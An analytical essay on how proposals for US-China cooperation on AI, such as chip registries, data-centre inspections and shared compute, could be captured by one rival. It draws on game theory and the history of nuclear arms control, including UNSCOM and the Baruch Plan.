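# Designing AI cooperation proposals that do little harm if rivals capture them

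## What competitive capture of a cooperation proposal is and how it does harm

A cooperation proposal is a plan for rival states to jointly limit, check or share some aspect of artificial intelligence. It might set a common limit on the size of AI systems, send inspectors into each side's data centres, or open a hotline for accidents. Many of these ideas come from attempts to control nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and they face some of the same obstacles. The people who write the proposals seldom have any say in which government takes one up or how that government uses it.

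Competitive capture occurs when one side adopts a cooperation proposal, or part of it, to gain an advantage over the other. It differs from regulatory capture, an older term for an industry gaining control of the agency that regulates it.

The problem has become more practical since the United States and China began official talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would open the dialogue by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech on 10 November describing plans to exchange testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, and also said that the two countries would go on competing. The same offices now handle both cooperation and rivalry,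 so a plan written for one could easily be used for the other.

### One event, two responses

Suppose investigators found clear proof that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Governments might respond with an international ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease). They might just as easily conclude that such research is powerful, speed up their own programmes and hide them better to avoid a scandal. People who plan for AI accidents use this thought experiment to argue that a lot depends on who first offers an explanation and a concrete request, perhaps within three days.

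The proof of a leak is hypothetical. When the expert group of the WHO, the UN's health agency, reported in June 2025, the agency's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a leak, had to remain open. But parts of both responses have already happened. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order also covered countries without adequate oversight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. It affected Americans too, because agencies had to prepare to suspend such federally funded work until a new policy was ready, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's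 *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. This national order therefore imposed some restraint without an agreement between states.

The opposite response has a precedent in the US reaction to the anthrax attacks of 2001. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2007 that the country had gone from 5 laboratories at the highest level of biological containment before the 2001 terrorist attacks to 15, at least one of them still in planning. Two years later GAO traced the wider expansion of high-containment laboratories to the need for medical countermeasures after the anthrax attacks, and found that it had started without a clear government-wide strategy. In August 2008, according to GAO testimony, the FBI alleged that the sole attacker had been a scientist at the Army's own infectious-disease institute. The building was well under way by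 then, so officials cannot fairly be accused of ignoring a warning about laboratories. They expanded the laboratories because they saw the attacks as exposing a gap in the country's defences, which was reasonable at the time.

People have to interpret events like these to draw a lesson from them. A comment under the forum post *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same will be true of an AI shock, an event such as an AI accident, attack or leap in capability that suddenly changes what governments are willing to do. The shock may open what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that was politically impossible can pass. Whichever plan is ready then may pass, in whole or in part.

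### Why the same tools serve both purposes

Most proposals on AI concern AI chips, the specialised processors that carry out the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run a model. "Computing power", or compute, means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it does, as in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can use chips to influence AI development. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists ways to do this, including tracking who holds chips, subsidies, trade policy and enforcing rules on AI developers.

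Export controls are national rules that deny or license the sale of a technology abroad, such as the US rules on AI chips bound for China. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that goodwill cannot replace verification, because each country runs the risk that the other will break the agreement and continue unsafe development. Export controls and verification both require knowing where chips are and what they are doing. This overlap makes capture easy, often without any bad faith by the engineers.

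### Four routes

States have long used arms control in ways that resemble competitive capture. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay in diplomatic history, distinguishes three aims states have in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage can propose stricter limits for its adversary than for itself, or equal limits on a weapon that its adversary needs more. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States held Japan to a ten-to-six disadvantage in naval strength. The essay argues that this can be more than cynicism, because if some states are more prone to war than others, limits that favour the peaceful ones may make war less likely. Capture is therefore not harmful by definition, and a government that practises it may sincerely believe it is keeping the peace.

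The simplest way to capture a cooperation proposal is to adopt its checks and drop the reciprocity. Suppose an institute designs a meter for data centres so that two rival states can each confirm that the other is not training a forbidden model. One state's legislature then requires the meter on every chip that the country's companies sell to the rival, but on none at home. Hardly any of the engineering has to change. The Chip Security Act, US legislation on location checks for exported chips, is a measure of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts the overlap between verifying agreements and controlling exports as a benefit, since checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries and bring chip companies more revenue. That may well be right, and a buyer might prefer a metered chip to no chip. But the buyer does not get a meter in the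 seller's own data centres, which the original design included.

A government may instead accept a proposal's warning but reject the cooperation it calls for. Suppose a scientist tells a parliamentary committee that AI systems may soon be able to disable power grids, and asks for a joint ban with the rival state. The committee thanks her and doubles the budget for the country's own system. There is a good deal of evidence that talk of an AI race sways policy in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tied AI to national security or global competition when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The paper considers this framing a nearly irresistible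 argument against meaningful regulation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) blame "AI safety" organisations as well as the industry. They argue that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk has helped to push AI into military use below the safety standards that such systems normally have to meet.

This evidence about rhetoric shows that warnings of danger and calls to race appear in the same documents. It is much harder to say whether any particular warning changed a budget, and companies seeking contracts would probably have made the race argument without help from safety advocates.

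Governments sometimes make offers that they want their rivals to refuse. A government might propose that both sides open every large data centre to inspectors within ninety days, knowing that its rival keeps military and civilian models in the same buildings. When the rival refuses, the government uses the refusal to justify a new national programme. An outsider can hardly tell this offer from an honest but clumsy one, so governments learn to suspect honest offers too. American commentary on China already shows this suspicion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish US think tank, writes that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes a similar view of the one official dialogue held under President Biden, in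 2024, saying that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. A Chinese official could reply that export controls were the obvious thing to discuss.

The last route uses the language of cooperation to build a bloc. For example, a state might launch a "global partnership for safe AI", with common standards and shared data centres, open to any country that buys no chips from its rival. Real proposals of roughly this shape are more open about excluding rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led allied partnership to develop the most capable AI systems. The paper argues that inviting adversaries would carry too much risk of espionage, but acknowledges that they could feel threatened. It suggests that the partnership could reassure them by making verifiable commitments and perhaps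 hosting inspections. However, agreements with adversaries come in the plan's fifth phase, so an excluded state would have to go through the earlier phases first.

### What goes wrong, and compared with what

The most obvious harm is faster development. The committee that doubled its budget has shortened the time left to reach any agreement. Cooperation can also leak capability to a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its discoveries have in a few cases inspired model designs that are more efficient but no safer, which helps developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under export controls. RAND compares this to a gift of seatbelts and brakes, which may help the recipient drive faster. US officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan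 the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. When capability leaks this way, the side that accepts the help captures the proposal and the side that offered it is harmed.

When the other side loses trust, it also tends to stop accepting the mechanism. The clearest case is the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. In 1996 US technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post investigation of March 1999, which reported that the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM's leaders denied any knowledge of the operation, which had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. They and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan,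 feared that the charges would hamper the verification of future arms control agreements.

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying and stopped cooperating in October 1998, months before the Post's story, and it had plenty to hide. The inspectors left that December and never returned, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998* recounts. So the revelation did not end the inspections, but it made a self-serving accusation look true and strengthened Russia's call to abolish the commission. The successor body that the Security Council created in December 1999 was weaker, and at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. The UN had imposed UNSCOM on Iraq, so there was no reciprocity to lose. A mutual scheme would depend more on trust, so the same trick could do more damage there.

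These harms count against a proposal only if the proposal made them more likely. Compared with a world in which nobody had made the proposal, a fair amount of the apparent damage can disappear. If a legislature was going to regulate exported chips anyway, a treaty design that it borrowed may have supplied only some vocabulary. The comparison also changes over time. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* describes how its author was once slightly against talking to governments about artificial general intelligence, for fear that they would invest in it. ChatGPT changed the author's mind, because the race had started regardless and speaking up could now do less harm. By the same reasoning, one more general warning in 2026 probably adds little to the race. A finished piece of engineering can add more. If nobody else would have built a reliable chip meter, its designers have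 given governments an option that they did not have before.

Misuse can leave an idea stronger. *Misrepresenting R2P and Advancing Norms* (Stefan and Weiss, 2010) examines three cases in which states wrongly invoked the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities. The United States and Britain invoked it over Iraq, Russia over South Ossetia, and France over Burma. Almost everyone else rejected the claims, and the arguments that followed helped to clarify what the principle covered. Three cases are not many, though, and debate can clarify a norm, which consists of words, more easily than it can repair an inspection system that has carried hidden antennas.

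### A test for each clause

The baseline can be used to test each clause of a proposal before publication. The test asks what would happen if one side adopted that clause alone, while the rest of the proposal lapsed and the other side did nothing. A clause passes if the result is no worse than having no proposal at all and both sides could still accept the clause later. Some clauses pass because no competitor would want them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that, for certain risks, a state that complied alone could fall behind while doing little to reduce the danger. Such a clause is safe from capture, but neither side will adopt it first.

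A hypothetical proposal between two rival countries, one of which designs most of the world's AI chips, has three clauses: a joint registry of chip owners, mutual inspection of large data centres, and a pool of computing power open to researchers from both countries.

The registry does worst. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, explains the registry's honest purpose. Inspectors who check a developer's declared training runs need a directory of chip owners to be confident that the developer has declared them all. But if only the chip-designing state adopts the registry, and applies it to foreign buyers, the directory becomes a record of the rival's computing capacity and a tool for enforcing export controls. It would also tend to grow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), renting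 chips remotely through the cloud has become the easiest way around controls on physical chips, so the registry would soon need to list cloud customers as well as owners. The rival would lose nothing if the state registered only the chips on its own territory. One sentence in the proposal could require each state to register its domestic chips first and leave foreign entries until both registries exist.

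Mutual inspection is harder to capture by statute, because one state cannot pass a law that gives it access to another's buildings. A state acting alone could open its own sites for nothing in return, which few governments will do, or demand entry without offering it, a proposal designed to be refused. The greater danger comes after both sides have agreed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and Iraq shows how a party can exploit inspections when its own equipment is in the room. The test therefore has to cover the tools as well as the right of entry, including who builds the cameras, who reads the data, and whether either side could secretly add something.

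Sharing computing power can fail in two ways. A state that gives its rival access without obtaining any limits in return strengthens the rival and gains no safety. US sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China are a commercial version of this. The Institute for Security and Technology says the sales increase China's ability to develop better frontier models, under licence terms that are difficult to audit and enforce. A state that offers access only to friendly third countries forms a bloc that excludes the rival. Tying each month's access to the other side's compliance would address the first failure but not the second, because the excluded rival has no access to lose.

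The test misses some cases. Two sides can adopt an identical clause and one can still gain an advantage, as when both accept equal limits on a weapon that only one of them needs. The test also can't be applied to the paragraphs that open most proposals, which describe how dangerous AI could become, because they contain nothing to adopt. Yet the committee with the doubled budget used only those paragraphs.

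## What models of rivalry say about captured proposals

The committee that doubled its budget may have only wanted to keep its country safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how states that are all content with the status quo can still leave one another worse off, because no higher authority enforces their promises. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, this explains how even states with compatible goals can end up at war. Whether a captured proposal makes matters worse depends on what the capturing state would do once it no longer had to fear its rival.

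### The same check in two games

Suppose that states A and B each choose between racing to build the most powerful AI and holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to lay out a view it opposes, that a state should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

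| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

Jervis also uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters who work together trap a stag and eat well, but any of them may run off after a hare. The table describes this game if a state that races alone gets 2 instead of 4.

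| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. A state that races gets 2 for certain, while one that holds back gets 3 if its rival does the same and nothing otherwise. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds.

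One-sided adoption of a joint proposal's checks hurts the other side in the prisoner's dilemma but can help it in the stag hunt. Suppose both sides are racing and A imposes the checks on B alone, strictly enough that B has to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A keeps racing and gets 4, while B falls from 2 to 0. In the stag hunt, A no longer has a reason to race, so it holds back too and both get 3, which leaves B better off even though it never agreed to the checks.

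A check that only reports what B is doing is less harmful. In the prisoner's dilemma, B keeps racing while observed, and both still get a payoff of 2. In the stag hunt, B can hold back first, knowing that A will see it and follow. Most of the harm comes from the power to deny B something, so a proposal that combines reporting and denial in one clause is more dangerous than one that separates them.

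Researchers disagree about which game describes AI rivalry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to reach AGI could dominate the others, since rivals might steal the model or sabotage the project, and the winner might lose control of its own system. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 and the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. But with those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the lone racer's payoff falls below 3.

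Proposal writers can't choose the game, but they can change some of the payoffs. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* lists conditions that make cooperation more likely, including small losses from being exploited and small gains from exploiting others. A clause that does little harm to the side it disadvantages is safer if a rival captures it, and easier for a nervous government to accept.

### Relative gains

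Governments may also care about how much their rivals get. In the 1980s, realists such as Joseph Grieco argued that a state will turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. Their opponents, such as Robert Keohane, thought states care mostly about their own gains. The Soviet Union's objections to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, seem to fit the realist view better.

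The dispute matters here because caring about being ahead can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state's satisfaction is its own payoff plus *k* times its lead over the rival, where *k* measures how much it cares about being ahead. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint still gives A 3, because neither side leads. Racing alone gives A 2 plus 2*k*. Once *k* is above one half, A prefers to race alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. B is then right to fear a one-sided check, even though nobody's material payoffs have changed.

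Robert Powell replied to the realists that states worry about a rival's lead when the rival could use it to attack with acceptable losses. Duncan Snidal showed that this worry usually weakens as the number of states grows. Neither point is very reassuring if two states dominate AI and each believes that a lead could be decisive. The harm done by captured proposals therefore depends partly on whether AGI would give its owner control over everyone else.

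### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspectors learn about the state they inspect, but the games so far treat a check as something that only watches or restrains. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that what inspectors learn is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, and what it reveals may help the other side attack or out-arm it.

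In their model state B may secretly build a weapon and state A would like to stop it. A can reward B for complying and withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. The deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay, which in slightly simplified notation means

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what B would gain by getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying (unrelated to the *k* above). B's attempt succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. With illustrative values of S = 20, G = 80, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, and ignoring the discount, monitoring has to catch at least 28 per cent of failed attempts in each period to keep B from cheating.

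Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, which is that B must not reveal so much that A would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works. In the stag hunt, such exposure raises A's payoff from racing alone, and enough of it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The security requirement is in effect a capture test that the inspected government carries out for itself.

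Resistance to inspections can mislead rivals, as it did in Iraq. To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Captured recordings show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. High-level US officials took the resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could count battleships without inspectors.

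The evidence is broad, but it doesn't measure how often the trade-off is to blame. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but that isn't the share of failed agreements that the trade-off explains. The model also predicts that states would always make a deal without the trade-off, which leaves little room for domestic politics. It assumes monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that deals get harder to sustain as the rate rises. This would be a problem for an AI check that often mistook ordinary computing for forbidden training.

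They suggest a trusted third party could do the inspecting, or better sensors could make inspectors unnecessary. UNSCOM's hidden antennas are a warning about relying on a third party. Designs for flexible hardware guarantees, which would let a chip prove that it is following agreed rules, are partly an attempt to make inspectors unnecessary.

### When nobody can tell civil from military

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see reveals more sensitive information when the technology is widespread. The paper covers 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some change category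 over time.

| Telling military from civilian use | Spread of the technology | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | 2, including long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Hard | Narrow | 6, including nuclear technology | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities, where states agreed |
| Easy | Wide | 16, including warships and aircraft | Many limits, which states checked from outside or through restricted visits |
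| Hard | Wide | 5, including drones and cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

The last row is what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. Nuclear power plants are also hard to tell from parts of a weapons programme, but an inspector who walks through one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

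Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and arms control on it to fail. They suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond only after the damage is done. Their forecast is an extrapolation, because their list leaves out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. It also concerns access to algorithms and the inner workings of AI systems, whereas most cooperation proposals start with chips and data centres, which are physical and easier to count. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, because the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model. Checking which one is running puts the proposal back in the dead zone.

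Governments can sometimes make the military uses of a technology easier to recognise. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe point out that long-range missiles and space rockets once used similar launch pads, but became easy to tell apart after the superpowers put their missiles in underground silos. Long-range rockets had few uses, though, and were never in the dead zone. For AI, which is spreading much more widely, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry a digital watermark or run on distinct hardware. A state that marked only its own military systems would do its rivals no harm. But the cartel would also impose stricter rules on non-members, which would be the bloc-building route to capture if a major power were left out.

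### Signals that a captor would not send

In a stag hunt, each side needs to know whether the other also prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one side should announce a series of small concessions, carry them out and invite the other to match them, while keeping enough strength to retaliate. Andrew Kydd later used game theory to ask how large such concessions have to be. A concession that is too small does not reassure the other side, because a state planning to exploit its rival would also be willing to make it.

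A useful signal must also burden an exploiter more than it burdens an honest state, because the exploiter has more to gain from being trusted and would accept a greater burden. In the tables, an exploiter with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs gains 2 if its rival stops racing (from 2 to 4), while a state with stag-hunt payoffs gains 1 (from 2 to 3). Opening one's largest data centre to foreign inspectors meets this requirement, since it is awkward mainly for a government conducting a forbidden training run there.

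This gives authors a reason to put the adopter's own obligations first. A government that wants the plan only as a weapon will skip that step, and its rival can see the omission. But an honest first step can still fail to persuade the rival. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences look for whatever fits their existing suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour, which favours monthly access to something over a single large gift.

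### What a proposal is worth

A simple calculation brings these points together. Let *a* be the probability that governments adopt a proposal as its authors meant, and *V* its value if they do. Let *c* be the probability of capture and *H* the harm that capture does. If nothing else happens, the proposal is worth

aV − cH

As an invented example, suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of being adopted as meant (a = 0.1), which would do good worth V = 100, and a 30% chance of being captured (c = 0.3), which would do harm of H = 40. Its expected value is 10 − 12 = −2, so it does slight harm on average. A redraft that lowers V to 80 but cuts H to 10 has an expected value of 8 − 3 = +5.

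The calculation leaves out the baseline, since either outcome might have come about without the authors. Write a₀ and c₀ for the probabilities without publication and a₁ and c₁ for those with it. Publishing pays when

(a₁ − a₀)V > (c₁ − c₀)H

If publication raises both probabilities, the increase in *a* divided by the increase in *c* must exceed H/V. For the original draft, H/V is 0.4, so publication must add more than four percentage points of proper adoption for every ten points of capture. For the redraft, the threshold is 1.25 points.

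A proposal can be worth publishing even if its value is negative. Suppose that without publication the original draft would have had a 0.05 chance of proper adoption and a 0.25 chance of capture. Silence is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 and publication −2, so publishing gains 3, because most of the risk of capture existed without it. If publishing a reciprocal version also makes a one-sided copy harder to defend, it may lower the chance of capture (c₁ < c₀). Publication is then better than silence whenever it doesn't reduce the chance of proper adoption.

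### Harmless but weak

Critics can object that a proposal too weak to hurt anyone in a rival's hands will also achieve little when both sides adopt it. Whether they are right depends on how likely proper adoption is compared with capture. The second draft gives up 20 units of *V* and saves 30 units of *H* compared with the first, so it is better when 30c is greater than 20a, that is, when proper adoption is less than one and a half times as likely as capture. With c = 0.3, the redraft is better only if a is below 0.45. If a were 0.5, the original would be worth 38 and the redraft 37. A plan that governments are likely to adopt as meant should therefore not give up strength to guard against capture.

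The objection also overlooks that weakening a proposal may improve its chances, as the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles suggests. The United States first asked for inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and according to Coe and Vaynman the Americans eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. They then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of the others. This weaker plan became a treaty, although everyone involved on the American side understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. In the example, if the redraft doubled *a* to 0.2, it would be worth 13.

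This has a limit because *V* may not fall smoothly. A check that catches too few violations to make cheating unprofitable falls below the floor and gives false assurance. In the example, the redraft becomes worthless once *V* drops below 30.

Reciprocity clauses can avoid much of the objection. Under such a clause, A's checks on B take effect only when B's checks on A do. If both sides adopt the plan, the condition is met and the clause has few drawbacks beyond some delay. If only one side adopts it, there are no checks to enforce. The clause can therefore reduce *H* much more than *V*.

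However, a legislature can copy the technical part of a proposal and delete such a clause. *H* then goes back to 40 while *V* stays at 80, and the proposal is worth −4, which is worse than the original. With the other numbers unchanged, the redraft is worth more than the original only if the chance that a captor deletes the clause is below about 78 per cent, and it has positive value only if that chance is below about 56 per cent. A condition built into the equipment, such as a meter that needs keys from both sides, is harder to remove.

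Reciprocity can also fail after both sides have signed. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats it as a path to cooperation when states deal with each other repeatedly, but stresses that they must be able to tell cooperation from defection. In the dead zone they often can't. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) complains that Washington keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. This is a sceptic's generalisation, but a threat to withdraw does little to deter cheating if nobody expects the government to carry it out. Withdrawing also can't undo some losses. A state can send inspectors home, but they keep what they have learned. And if one side believes that a few more months of racing will give it a decisive lead, the prospect of losing future cooperation won't restrain it.

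### Where the arithmetic runs out

Nobody knows *a* or *c* for any real proposal. With the other numbers unchanged, the original draft breaks even at *a* = 0.12, and no forecaster can reliably tell a 12 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one. *V* and *H* are no easier to measure, since *V* may be a catastrophe that didn't happen and *H* a loss of trust between two governments.

The games are also simpler than the governments they represent. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* calls the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt "usually inadequate models" of cooperation between states and asks for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that policymakers have historically pursued several aims in the same negotiation. A government with several aims may not have a single set of payoffs, and its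 officials may disagree about which game they are in.

Comparing two drafts requires less precise estimates than deciding whether either should exist. In this example, an author who thinks capture is at least as likely as proper adoption should prefer the redraft, whatever the exact probabilities, as long as the estimates of the value it loses and the harm it avoids are roughly right.

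## What happened to cooperation proposals in the nuclear age

Nobody knows the probabilities for AI, but there is a nuclear record. For four decades, American and Soviet leaders took up plans for cooperation while trying to get ahead of each other, and historians can now read what some of them wrote in private.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee handed the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a UN agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could feed a weapon. Countries would keep their power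 stations and ordinary research. The agency would also guard against capture by spreading its plants around the world, so that no state would end up with most of them if the system broke down.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report left some openings for abuse. The United States would reveal its knowledge in stages, and Acheson's committee estimated that even the first stage could cut up to a year from a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in an additive in the hope of making the fuel useless for weapons. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and it turned out not to work.

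President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest account for people interested in AI, says Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants. The scientists who supported the original plan were unhappy but unprepared, and they never found an effective response.

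Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international agency and added penalties. The March report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no veto should protect a violator. Under his plan, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their power to block action on atomic matters. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the report had.

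His change to the order of events mattered more. Baruch wanted the agency to start by collecting complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. This formally applied to everyone, but Zaidi and Dafoe call it a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States gave up little, and Washington could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The idea of stages predated Baruch. State Department records show him pointing out that it was deeply embedded in the March report and that two leading senators insisted on it. The consultants had left the sequence vague, and Baruch specified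 one that favored the United States.

The clause on the veto probably gained the United States nothing, and it gave Soviet diplomats something to attack other than inspections. Wallace argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates who had applauded the speech privately called the clause "unrealistic". That autumn Acheson was still complaining that the public confused enforcement with inspection, according to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

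Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an immediate ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy theirs within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Historians think Soviet leaders never expected the United States to agree, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that by mid-1946 American officials were also negotiating only for propaganda.

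Soviet leaders also captured the language of inspection, as cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, add inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb had been running since August 1945. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

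There is little evidence that the Baruch Plan itself caused much damage. Both bomb programmes carried on during the talks and almost certainly would have done so without them. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan's failure overdetermined, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. However, in a 1949 book the military analyst George Eliot used the plan for joint control as a pretext for war, urging Washington to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted it. The government did not follow his advice.

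The idea of an international agency survived in a smaller form. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's uranium. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. One failed plan can't establish that, but the IAEA's survival supports it to some extent.

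Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that ideas that look naive can become official policy after a shock, but that they need the support of hard-headed officials, who tend to drop them quickly. They also conclude that secrecy distorts the debate. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but secrecy rules kept such doubts from being properly debated. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Overestimating a lead makes a reciprocal offer look like a needless concession, and a government could make the same mistake about AI.

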